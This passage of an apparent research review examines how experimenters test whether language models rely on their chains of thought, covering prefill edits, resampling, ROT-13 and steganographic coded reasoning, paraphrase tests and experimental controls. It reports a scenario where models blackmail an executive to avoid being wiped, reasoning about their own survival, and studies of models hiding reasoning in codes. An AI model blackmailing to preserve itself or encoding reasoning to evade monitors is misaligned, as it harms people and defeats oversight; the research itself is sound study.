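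Requiring an immediate verdict, by contrast, makes detection look worse. In a separate comparison on tampered thinking, Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy rose from 72% to 96% when it could reason first. Warning the model about prefills at the start of the conversation also raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the kind of tampering, so mentioning possible edits changes the behaviour being tested.

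Models rarely comment on tampering unless asked. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models ordinary conversations in which they had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replacements from originals. Given one of each, it would rate the replacement as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn. A model's failure to mention an edit is therefore weak evidence that it accepted the edit.

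Formatting can also reveal an edit. In tests on coding transcripts, the researchers' software added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think the messages weren't its own, and removing the tags changed how often models denied writing the text.

### From preferences to mathematics

These results may not carry over to mathematics, because a preference question has no correct answer. Nothing in the question contradicts an argument for blockbuster games, so a model that returns to indie games is following its own existing preference. In a mathematics problem, the model can check the inserted step. If that step says three boxes of 12 pens hold 46 pens, the model may correct the total to 36 just as it would correct its own mistake, without any sign that it suspects someone else wrote the step.

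The selection of questions also affects how well the model can resist an edit. Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the model always made the same choice, so it had a stable answer to return to. On a hard mathematics problem, the model may have no such answer until it has worked through the steps.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open-weight models could detect edits to real reasoning sections. They ran GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking on GPQA Diamond, 200 MMLU-Pro questions, and AIME 2025. They altered half the chains, told the models that an alteration was possible, and asked whether one had occurred.

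The models did only modestly better than guessing, and often not significantly so. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, most couldn't reliably tell when the second half of the chain was missing. Results were similar when the researchers swapped in another model's chain for the same question, which of these tests comes closest to measuring whether a model recognizes its own work. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance. Detection tended to be better on AIME than on the other two benchmarks, but AIME has only 30 problems.

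Models noticed an irrelevant extra step more easily than any other edit. When Napa and colleagues told the models that a chain from MMLU-Pro contained one, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They almost never located a deleted or reworded step. They spotted changes in other models' chains about as well as in their own, which suggests that they were noticing oddities rather than recognising their own style.

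Napa and colleagues also summarise an informal study by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), who edited the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500. The models rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. This is a problem for error injection, which relies on edits that affect the answer.

The studies agree fairly well about open-weight models. The three that Wang and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, hardly ever flagged tampering either. Most of the experiments on altered chains used open-weight models, so explicit suspicion probably explains few of their results. But a model can still process an edited step differently without saying so.

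### An edit can change how the model works

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a master's project at Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue that intervening on a chain can change the mechanism the researcher is trying to measure. They studied how GPT-OSS-20B adds pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, its chain adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

The researchers changed a number in one step and checked what the model wrote next. If the second sum becomes 611 + 30, a model that uses the written number should write 641. GPT-OSS-20B gave the altered result for this step only 21.1% of the time, which suggests that it mostly ignores the written number.

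Another possible explanation is that the model normally uses the number but turns to other information when the number looks wrong. To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, while it solved 20 other sums with no edits. They then forced the model to use those patterns on the edited chains.

| Attention patterns used on the edited chain | Altered result (%) |
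| --- | --- |
| The model's own response to the edit | 21.1 |
| Copied from other edited chains | 14.7 |
| Copied from unedited chains | 73.3 |

The second row is the control. It shows that copying attention patterns from another sum doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. The model followed the edit only when it had to read the edited chain the way it reads an unedited one.

This is good evidence that the model reads an edited chain differently, but the edit was unusually easy to notice. The first sum still gave 511, so the chain contradicted itself and the correct number was right next to the wrong one. An edit that changed 511 in both places might not have the same effect. The researchers also used a program to write all the chains in a fixed format. The pattern was weaker at most other steps. When the model could keep writing after an edit, it openly corrected the number in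 nearly three quarters of a sample of 60 chains.

The leftover numbers also weaken another of Kang and colleagues' conclusions. When they altered the final sum, which the model only had to copy, the model still gave the original answer about half the time. They infer that in those cases it had worked out the answer independently of the chain. But the unedited steps still led to the original answer, so the model may have used those steps instead.

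If Kang and colleagues are right, tests that edit a model's chain of thought can underestimate how much the model relies on it. In Jia and Mu's experiment, only 3.9% of errors carried through to Gemma's answers on GSM8K, but Gemma may rely on its steps much more when nobody has changed them. This objection applies less to their result on multistep arithmetic, because 64.5% of errors carried through there.

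### Letting the model write the alternative

Researchers can avoid unnatural edits by resampling, which means having the model write the replacement itself. Bogdan and colleagues did this to compare continuations with and without a given sentence. For those without it, the model restarted from just before the sentence and wrote a new one.

Often the new sentence means the same as the old one, and then the comparison shows little. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use a second model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They keep only the continuations where the new sentence is sufficiently different from the original, with a similarity below the median for all pairs of sentences in their data. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is then

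importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the final answer when the chain keeps Sᵢ, A′ is the answer after resampling, Tᵢ is the new sentence, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D[ p ‖ q ] = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over the possible answers a

Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of runs that contain a particular sentence and 20 in the rest. When it writes something else in that sentence's place, it answers 19 in 40% of runs and 20 in 60%. The sentence's importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. A sentence with no effect scores 0. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made the model more or less accurate.

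In one case from the study, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 needs only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. The share of continuations that ended correctly fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and accuracy rose sharply. The researchers could measure the effect of that decision without writing any of the chain themselves.

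### When the removed idea comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove the idea, because the model may write it again later. *Thought Branches* handles this by resampling again each time the idea returns. The number of rounds it takes to get rid of the idea is called its resilience. The researchers then calculate importance from only those continuations where the idea never reappears:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

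They applied this to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive, and their chains of thought often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

Across four reasoning models, these sentences about survival disappeared after one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to shifting an otherwise even choice between two outcomes by 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. The simpler measure, which did not allow for repeats, had given all kinds of sentence roughly equal importance.

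The stricter measure selects continuations by what the model wrote later. Those in which an idea never reappears may differ from the rest in other ways, and these differences could account for part of the measured effect.

### Are the model's own sentences more effective?

*Thought Branches* also compares resampling with ordinary edits. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's chain or from a different chain by the same model. For the resampled, on-policy version, they had the model write many next sentences at the insertion point and chose ones with the intended meaning. The table gives the share of insertions after which the model carried on as if nothing had changed.

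| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail (%) | Whistleblowing (%) | Mathematics (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model's chain | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model was less likely to ignore resampled sentences than other insertions. Resampled sentences also had much larger effects on the final decision, in some cases eliminating blackmail, while the effects of the others clustered near zero.

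Resampled sentences don't show the same advantage on the mathematics problems. The model ignored them most often and ignored handwritten sentences least often, though resampled sentences still scored highest on a separate 0-to-5 scale of immediate effect, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. Since most prefill experiments use mathematics, it isn't safe to assume that their handwritten edits understate effects.

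The advantage in the two scenarios could arise without the model recognising its own writing, because a sentence written for one point in a chain usually says something specific about what came before. In one chain, the model had speculated that someone else might have the executive's passcode, and the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" led it to drop the idea and consider writing to the board. In another, the researchers inserted "But I'm not sure" from a different model's chain after a plain statement of fact. There was nothing in particular to be unsure about, and the model ignored the inserted sentence.

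### What resampling gives up

Resampling can show that a step matters, but the experimenter no longer chooses what the replacement contains. To test whether the model calculates its answer from a number in the chain, the experimenter needs a particular wrong number there, and resampling rarely produces it. A model that almost always calculates three boxes of 12 correctly might need thousands of attempts before it wrote 46, and might never write it.

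This method also works poorly for steps that the model nearly always writes, which may be the ones the answer depends on most. If 95 of 100 new sentences mean the same as the original, only five continuations are left for the comparison.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. With 100 continuations from every sentence, and an average of half the chain left to write, analysing one chain takes about 30 million tokens. *Thought Branches* therefore describes the method as better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

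Resampling a step measures how much it matters in reasoning the model would plausibly produce. Editing a step by hand tests whether the answer follows content the researcher chose, but the model may treat that content as suspect.

### Which models accept prefilled reasoning?

Both methods require the model to continue from a partial chain, and many models don't allow this. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and hosting company, with models from 14 developers. They gave each combination three unfinished replies, such as "I prefer coffee because I", and checked whether it completed the sentence or started again. Only 23 continued all three.

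Passing that test shows only that a model accepts text inserted in its visible answer. Claude Opus 4.5 passed, but the researchers still had to imitate its reasoning with a tag. Anthropic has since blocked prefilling of the visible answer as well in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

Napa and colleagues report that the interfaces to proprietary frontier models don't support prefilled chains. The four open-weight models in their study do, and so does GPT-OSS-20B, which Kang and colleagues could also alter internally. Napa and colleagues suspect that proprietary models would be the best at noticing edits, but outside researchers can't check this without access to the models' reasoning sections.

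## How can the test be run when the reasoning is encoded?

The experiments so far used reasoning that a person can read. A model can also produce encoded reasoning, where it writes its steps in a form that a human reader can't directly understand, either because it was prompted to or because it learned to in training.

Encoding the reasoning makes the results of a prefill intervention harder to interpret. If a model ignores a changed code word, it may be unable to read the code, which isn't a concern when the changed value is a number in plain English. A correct chain of code words is also ambiguous, because the model may have computed each value internally and then translated it into code, without using what it wrote.

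### Steps that are present but perhaps unused

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to reason in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. They had first asked several open-weight models to reason this way, but none could do so legibly, even when asked to name the capital of Hawaii.

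They then gave the trained model 50 questions about state capitals. One asked for the capital of the state in which the first American woman in space was born. To answer Sacramento, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. When the chains were translated back into English, 73.5% named the right person and 83.7% named the right state. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly.

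The chains therefore usually contain the intermediate steps, but that doesn't show the model used them. It may be able to get from the question to Sacramento in a single pass, without using the steps it writes. Fang and Marks were studying how to decode the reasoning from the model's internal states, so they didn't change any of the steps. Their percentages imply that at least about one chain in ten named the right state without naming the right person, so the model doesn't seem to need to write out every step.

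They also found that the answer was more likely to be correct when the chain spelled the state's name accurately. That could be because the model read the state from its chain and looked up the capital, or because it knew the state from the start and that knowledge shaped both the chain and the answer.

The model's internal states don't show whether it reads its encoded reasoning either. Fang and Marks used the logit lens, which shows what token a middle layer would produce if the model skipped the remaining layers. This often gave the English word that the model was about to spell in ROT-13. The model therefore had the plain word available as it wrote the code, but it may or may not have read the code afterwards. To find out, a researcher could change California to Texas in ROT-13, delete the rest of the chain, and see whether the model answers Austin.

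### Six prefills for one question

Suppose a model has to add 4, 7, 2, 9 and 5 one at a time, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. The running values are 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. In an invented code, "river" means 0, "lamp" means 1 and "stone" means 2. The coded chain is "lamp stone lamp lamp river".

The researcher prefills the first three values but changes the third from 1 to 2. A model that reads its chain adds 9 to 2 and keeps 2, then adds 5 and keeps 1, so it answers 1, while a model that computes silently from the original numbers answers 0. The prefill stops early so that the model can't copy the answer.

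A full test compares six prefills. The table assumes that a model which relies on its chain can't do the sum silently.

| Condition | Prefill | Model that reads the chain | Model that reads digits but not the code | Model that computes silently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chain | (none) | Guesses | Guesses | 0 |
| Correct plain | 1, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong plain | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
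| Correct encoded | lamp stone lamp | 0 | Guesses | 0 |
| Wrong encoded | lamp stone stone | 1 | Guesses | 0 |
| Random code words | river lamp river | 2 | Guesses | 0 |

Comparing the correct plain chain with no chain shows whether written steps help on this task. If the model already scores 95% without a chain, an encoded chain can't raise the score much, and the model could be getting every correct answer without using the written steps. Comparing the wrong plain chain with the correct one shows how closely the model follows written values when it can read them easily.

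If a model can use the code, it should do better with the correct encoded chain than with no chain. But the chain also adds tokens, and extra tokens alone can help some models. A chain of random code words controls for this because it has the same vocabulary and length but the wrong values. A model that gains only from the extra tokens will do equally well with both chains, while a model that reads the code will do worse with the random one because it will use the wrong values.

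The wrong encoded chain tests whether the answer follows a particular coded value. In the example, the effect is

P(answer = 1 | wrong encoded) − P(answer = 1 | correct encoded)

The researcher calculates the same difference for the plain chains. Suppose the difference is 0.85 in plain text and 0.05 in code. The model follows values written in plain text but not these code words, so the researcher then asks it to translate the code words into digits. If it can't, the result shows only that the model can't decode them. If the translation is correct, the model probably doesn't use the code words in its reasoning even though it can decode them.

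Sums modulo 3 suit this test because an error shifts every later running value by the same amount. Each later value shows whether the model followed the error, returned to the true sum, or did neither. A task with only two possible values has no third outcome, so a model that has lost track of the sum will appear to follow the error half the time.

### One coded letter

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a small version of this test. The model tracked a coin through a series of flips, writing one letter for heads and another for tails, and answered 98% of 320 questions correctly. Accuracy stayed at 98% when the researchers prefilled the start of the first line without a letter, so prefilling alone did not reduce accuracy. When the prefill also included a letter, the same one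 for every question, accuracy fell to 56% with one letter and 55% with the other.

The model was probably not guessing, even though those scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give. If heads and tails are equally likely after the first flip, the fixed letter is right for half the questions, and the model should score its usual 98% on those. To average 56% overall, it must have scored about 14% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. The model apparently took the wrong letter as the state of the coin and carried it through the remaining flips. Skaf and colleagues also read some of the outputs and report that the model continued its reasoning from the inserted letter.

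### Accuracy with coded steps

In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) compared accuracy with and without coded steps on a wider range of models. They switched off ordinary reasoning, so any written steps had to appear in the visible output. Their tasks included running sums and a version of the A₅ problem in which the model follows a ball hidden under one of five cups. As with the 60-way version, theory suggests that a single pass can't solve long sequences.

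On the A₅ problem with ten moves, GPT-5.5 was the only one of eight models to score significantly higher with an open word code than with no chain, and it needed a few worked examples to do so. It was also the only model to gain significantly from the word code on a ten-step running sum modulo 2. It had little room to improve on that task, since it got 45 of 50 questions right with no chain.

GPT-5.5 gained much more on a 24-step sum modulo 2, where it recorded each running value by making an arbitrary choice in its solution to a separate problem. It answered 92% correctly, compared with 46%, no better than guessing, when it had to answer immediately. The recorded values were correct at all 24 positions. The other eight models tested on this task lost track of the running value partway through.

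This comparison is imperfect because, with the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a long solution to the other problem before answering, while the no-chain baseline left that problem out. A closer control would have the model write the same kind of solution but make its choices at random. Still, the 46-point gain is larger than any gain from filler described earlier, and extra tokens alone don't easily explain a correct running value at every step. GPT-5.5 was very probably reading its own coded values. Schulz and colleagues did not check this by altering those values, though they did so with other models.

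### A gain that did not come from the code

When a model is more accurate with encoded reasoning, the code isn't always the cause. In 2025, Artur Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 scored about 75.5% on a task that required tracking a changing state when told to encode its steps in either of two codes, and 72.1% without a code. Schulz and colleagues noticed that the instructions for the codes also explained the task in more detail than the baseline prompt did.

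GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so the experiment was repeated on seven models of similar ability, with an added baseline that included the same explanation but no request to encode anything. The explanation alone raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models. Compared with this fairer baseline, one code helped none of the models, while the other still helped two, by 3.7 points for GPT-5-nano and 5.3 points for Qwen3-235B in a larger follow-up.

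The models hadn't written any coded steps, so even that remaining gain didn't come from reading them. Decoding the responses recovered the correct states no more often than chance, and responses that happened to decode better were no more likely to end in a correct answer.

The extra text didn't explain the gain either. On 12-step questions, Qwen3-235B scored 58.3% when told to use the code, 49.9% on the fairer baseline, and 48.6% when it had no code but first wrote a full answer to another question. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to encode each step made the model work through the task in order, but they didn't test this. A researcher should therefore check that the coded values are correct before testing whether the model uses them.

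### Changing one coded value

Schulz and colleagues tested whether models use their coded values by making the same kind of edit that Jia and Mu made in plain text. They trained open-weight models to record running values in code, then changed one value, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The chains had nine steps, and they changed the value at each step 20 times, which gave 180 continuations per model and task. Without any change, the models' coded values were 81% to 100% accurate.

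The table shows what happened to the values after the error. The last column is the remainder.

| Model | Task | Followed the error (%) | Returned to the true value (%) | Neither (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Sum modulo 3 | 28 | 43 | 29 |
| Inkling-Small | Sum modulo 3 | 53 | 24 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120B | A₅ | 39 | 18 | 43 |
| Inkling-Small | A₅ | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | A₅ | 32 | 31 | 37 |

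A model that guessed every later value would match the error a third of the time on the sum and a fifth of the time on A₅. By that standard, Inkling-Small clearly used its coded values on both tasks. On A₅, Inkling-Small and gpt-oss-120B returned to the true value about as often as a guesser would, so neither shows any sign of tracking the ball silently. On the sum, Nemotron-3-Super followed the error slightly less often than a guesser would, despite having the same training on that task as Inkling-Small, so whether a model uses its code doesn't depend only on the task.

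These averages combine very different results for different positions. When the researchers changed the first position, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also trained on the sum modulo 3, followed the error in only 2.5% of later values. The rate rose to 8%, 19% and 45% for the next three positions, and to between 80% and 95% after that. In the A₅ models, the rate rose from about 20% at the first position to between 65% and 80% at the last ones.

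The likely reason is that the model can add two or three numbers silently but not seven. After an early error, it can work out the next value from the question and write it down correctly, and the later values can then build on that one. After a late error, the model would have to redo most of the sum in one pass, and it usually continues from the wrong value instead.

Other results from the same study fit this explanation. Models that failed to learn to reason in a code typically still wrote the first few values correctly and guessed the rest. The correct values stopped at about the third or fourth position, which is also about where models stopped recovering from errors. An experiment that changed only the first value would have missed most of the dependence on the chain.

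Two other models, trained on a nine-step sum modulo 2, followed the error in 84% and 71% of later values. A model that output random values would match the error half the time on this task, so the 71% is fairly weak evidence. One of the two models had been rewarded for its final answer but never for its intermediate values. Those values still became fully accurate as its answers improved, which suggests that its answers depended on them.

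Schulz and colleagues call their results "good, but not conclusive, evidence" that the successful models reason through their coded values. They point out that an inserted error puts the model in an unusual situation, so the test shows only whether the model follows the chain or its silent computation when the two disagree. The A₅ task doesn't remove the doubt, because a large model might be able to compute nine or ten moves in one pass. However, the wrong value was an ordinary symbol from the model's own code, so although it contradicted the numbers in the question, its style didn't reveal that it had been inserted.

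### Rewording the chain

A researcher can change a coded value only if they know the code, but they can use paraphrasing without knowing it. A second model rewrites the chain in different words with the same meaning, and the researcher checks whether accuracy falls. If it does, the original wording may have carried information beyond its ordinary meaning.

Lanham and colleagues used this test in 2023 to look for hidden codes in ordinary reasoning. A language model reworded the opening sentences of each chain, and their assistant then finished the chain and answered. The paraphrasing model never saw the question, so it was unlikely to add a solution of its own. The researchers didn't reword the later sentences because these almost always state the answer, which would survive any rewording.

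Accuracy with the paraphrased openings closely matched accuracy with the originals on almost all of the eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the particular phrasing was unlikely to explain why chains of thought helped. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on seven of those tasks the whole chain changed accuracy by less than five percentage points. A paraphrase would have made little difference there even if wording had accounted for the entire change. A large effect of wording could have appeared only on AQuA, where the chain added 15 points.

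Paraphrasing should visibly damage an openly coded chain. A paraphrasing model that doesn't know the code might change "lamp" to "lantern" and lose the value 1 that "lamp" stood for. But *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) shows that paraphrasing can fail to remove information carried above the level of wording, so an unchanged score doesn't rule out every kind of encoding.

### Testing the paraphrase on a known code

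Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, tested whether paraphrasing detects a known code. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open-weight reasoning model, on worked solutions with the numbers and important terms replaced according to a fixed codebook. The three tasks were rearranging binary strings, calendar arithmetic, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. They chose tasks on which another small model had scored 15% to 18% without a chain of thought and 92% to 100% with one.

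They use three scores, each based on the probability p of the model's original answer. The scores are easier to read in terms of s = −log p, which is 0 when the model is certain of that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely:

Necessity = [s(no chain) − s(own chain)] ÷ [s(no chain) + s(own chain)]

Substantivity = [s(irrelevant chain) − s(own chain)] ÷ [s(irrelevant chain) + s(own chain)]

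Paraphrasability = [s(own chain) − s(paraphrased chain)] ÷ [s(own chain) + s(paraphrased chain)]

The irrelevant chain contains reasoning about a different task and has the same number of tokens. All three scores lie between −1 and 1. If a model reasons in ordinary language, Necessity and Substantivity should be positive and Paraphrasability should be close to 0. If it relies on a code, Necessity and Substantivity should still be positive, but Paraphrasability should be negative.

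Paraphrasability detected the code. On all three tasks, it moved away from the original model's score in the expected direction during training. Liu and colleagues found similar scores when a different model wrote the paraphrases. However, the signal was clearest early in training and could fade later, most visibly on the grid task, so a test of only the finished model might have missed the code. Liu and colleagues also had difficulty training models to use the code without losing accuracy, which they think may explain some of the irregular results.

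The scores can exaggerate small changes when the model is nearly certain. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, Paraphrasability is −0.84. If it lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the score is −0.82, although the model would almost always give the same answer. Researchers should therefore report the probabilities as well.

A negative score also doesn't show that the model calculates from its coded steps. Paraphrasing disrupts all the code words, including the answer if the chain states it in code, so a model that only decoded its own conclusion would get a negative score too. The prompts for the coded models included the codebook and an example, so the results may not carry over to a model that has to remember its code.

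### Another language as a mild code

Reasoning in a foreign language is a mild form of encoding, because the model may understand it even when some readers can't. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, reasoning in the language of the question. They then placed the reasoning from one language under the same question in another language and forced the model to answer.

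The model answered 87% of the Chinese questions correctly when given its own Chinese reasoning, but only 40% when given Telugu reasoning. On the Telugu questions, it scored 38% with Telugu reasoning and 87% with Chinese reasoning. Accuracy depended much more on which reasoning the model received than on the language of the question.

This doesn't necessarily mean the model could read each language well. The answers are numbers, so the model could copy a result without understanding the words around it, as it could with plain-text transplants. When Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning, the same model gave that wrong number as its answer 26% of the time in English and 63% of the time in Japanese.

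Translating the prefilled reasoning helps show whether low accuracy comes from mistakes in the reasoning or from the model's difficulty reading it. If the model had struggled to read Telugu, translating the Telugu reasoning into English should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points for 10 of the 11 question languages. Translating Swahili reasoning raised accuracy by at most 3 points. Zhao and colleagues write that translation usually helped with both languages, but their figures support this only for Swahili. The low scores seem to come mainly from mistakes in the original reasoning. To run the same check on a code, a tester can translate the model's own coded chain into plain text, prefill each version, and see whether the plain one gives higher accuracy.

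## Which controls does a sound experiment need?

A prefill experiment compares accuracy between two sets of runs, which usually differ in more than the edit. The edited chain may also be shorter, contain odd text, or no longer state an answer. A control run has one of these extra differences but not the edit. Experiments that copy internal states between runs have the same problem, and *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a rule that suits both methods. An effect has to exceed that of a matched control, so a difference from an unmodified run isn't enough.

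### Putting the chain back unchanged

Researchers should compare the answers a model gives after an edited chain with those it gives after its own unedited chain, pasted in the same way. Pasting alone can change the answer, because the software may split the text into different tokens, lose a line break, or close the reasoning with a phrase the model rarely writes. Researchers who compare against the model's original answers instead will mistake any damage from these faults for an effect of the edit.

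Huang and colleagues avoided this mistake in their study of programming tasks. Their baseline was the program that Qwen3-32B wrote from the full chain, and on the two code-writing benchmarks its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the original for all four source models.

The choice of baseline mattered more on the third set of tasks, 328 real bugs selected from the BugsInPy benchmark. R1-Distill-Llama-70B originally fixed 5.8% of the bugs. Qwen3-32B fixed 6.8% when given that model's full chains and 5.7% when given only the first half of each. Removing half the chain therefore lowered the fix rate by 0.1 percentage points relative to the original answers and by 1.1 points relative to the regenerated ones. One point is only about three bugs, so neither figure is reliable, but using the original answers, which are the wrong baseline, would have hidden most of the apparent loss.

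### What the model can do without the chain

If a model can answer from the question alone, almost any edit to the chain will leave its answers unchanged. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, therefore requires a no-chain run showing that the chain clearly improves accuracy before anyone interprets an edit. On 60 hard problems, the small model Phi-3-mini met this requirement, scoring 80% with a chain and 23% without one. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 18% and 8%, a difference that could be chance, and Garcia treats that model's results on those problems as descriptive only.

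A run without a chain of thought is much shorter than a run with one, and extra tokens alone help some models. Replacing the chain with filler of equal length controls for this difference. Researchers should try more than one kind of filler, since some kinds distract the model.

### Harmless edits and matching transplants

Some answers will change simply because the text was edited. Researchers can measure how many by using placebo edits, which reword the text but preserve its meaning. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) includes them in all three of its task types (arithmetic, logic circuits, and paths through networks). A placebo should resemble the real edit in size and position. If the real edit changes "three boxes of 12 make 36 pens" to "three boxes of 12 make 46 pens", a suitable placebo is "there are 36 pens in three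 boxes of 12".

For a transplant, the equivalent control is congruent reasoning, which fits the prompt and leads to the answer the model would have given anyway. Okcu and colleagues' matched pairs served as this control in the grid experiment, and showed that pasting in most of a chain did little damage by itself.

A congruent transplant can also come from a different problem with the same answer. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* describes this as a same-answer control for internal states, and it can be applied to text too. Suppose the answer to the problem about pens is 29, and the model is given a chain about train times that also ends in 29. If the model still answers 29, it is probably taking the number from the text without following the steps.

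Another control is to shuffle the tokens of the transplanted reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, coherent reasoning for the opposite answer swayed the diffusion models about 28 percentage points more often than the same tokens in random order.

### Leaving the stated answer alone

Many chains of thought end by stating the answer, so an edit near the end may change that statement along with the reasoning. Garcia tested how much this matters using GSM8K's worked solutions, which end with a sentence like "The answer is 24". Errors in the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. Because the last third includes the stated answer, the drop may not mean that the last few reasoning steps were important.

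Garcia then removed the sentence that stated the answer and repeated the test. Errors in the last third now lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%, compared with 76 points before. So nearly all of the original drop had come from the stated answer.

A further experiment varied the steps and the final line separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Steps | Correct final line (%) | Wrong final line (%) |
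| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Correct | 100 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Wrong | 95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong | 99 | 5 |

When the final line was correct, damaging the steps lowered accuracy by at most 5 points. A researcher who altered the steps but kept the correct answer would see almost no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the models can't use the steps. When the final line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one. Garcia emphasises that the final line dominated, but these results also show that the models used the steps when the two conflicted.

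Someone else wrote the solutions, so the experiment measures how a model reads a finished solution, not how it uses its own chain of thought. The tendency to copy also varies between models. Qwen 2.5-32B answered 94% of problems correctly despite a wrong final line, while Qwen 2.5-7B answered none correctly. However, Garcia gave the smaller model a more forceful wrong answer. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), removing the sentences that declared an answer made little difference, and the model followed a swapped wrong answer only 6% to 8% of the time. Each new combination of model and task therefore needs its own check.

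The cleanest solution is to remove the stated answer from both the original and the edited chain, which requires finding where it first appears. For AIME problems, *Reasoning that Travels* searches the text for the correct integer standing alone. This is quick but can also match an intermediate result. For the other benchmarks, it uses a second language model to find the first complete statement of the answer.

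The placeholder that replaces the deleted sentence also needs testing. In one version, Garcia used "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Phi-3-mini gave a number with the wrong sign on 58 of 100 problems, and Qwen 2.5-7B did so on 94 of 100. Damaging the end of the chain raised Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 6% to 16%, apparently because it also damaged the placeholder. Using a plainer placeholder raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy on the undamaged chains from 41% to 90%.

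### Faults outside the chain

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, nearly drew the wrong conclusion because of a length limit. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. In the first full run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to help, as the model recommended walking in 45% to 95% of replies, depending on the system prompt.

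However, 35 of the replies with reasoning contained no recommendation. Jo read them and found that 31 had hit the token limit in the middle of the reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every reply finished, and the model recommended walking 85% to 100% of the time, the same range as without reasoning.

The same fault could easily also distort a prefill experiment. A model that notices a wrong step may write more as it checks its work, and so hit the length limit more often. If researchers count unfinished replies as wrong, the edit will seem more harmful than it is. They should report the share of unfinished replies in every condition and read a sample of those replies.

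The way the model gives its answer can also distort the results. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had a habit of boxing answers, which had a large effect on its MMLU-Pro results. The model chose option A 68% of the time after a chain that contained a box, and 11% of the time after one that didn't. Its accuracy was 34% with a box and 72% without. Overall it scored 61%, compared with 70% for the smaller Qwen3-4B, but the two models were about level on chains without a box.

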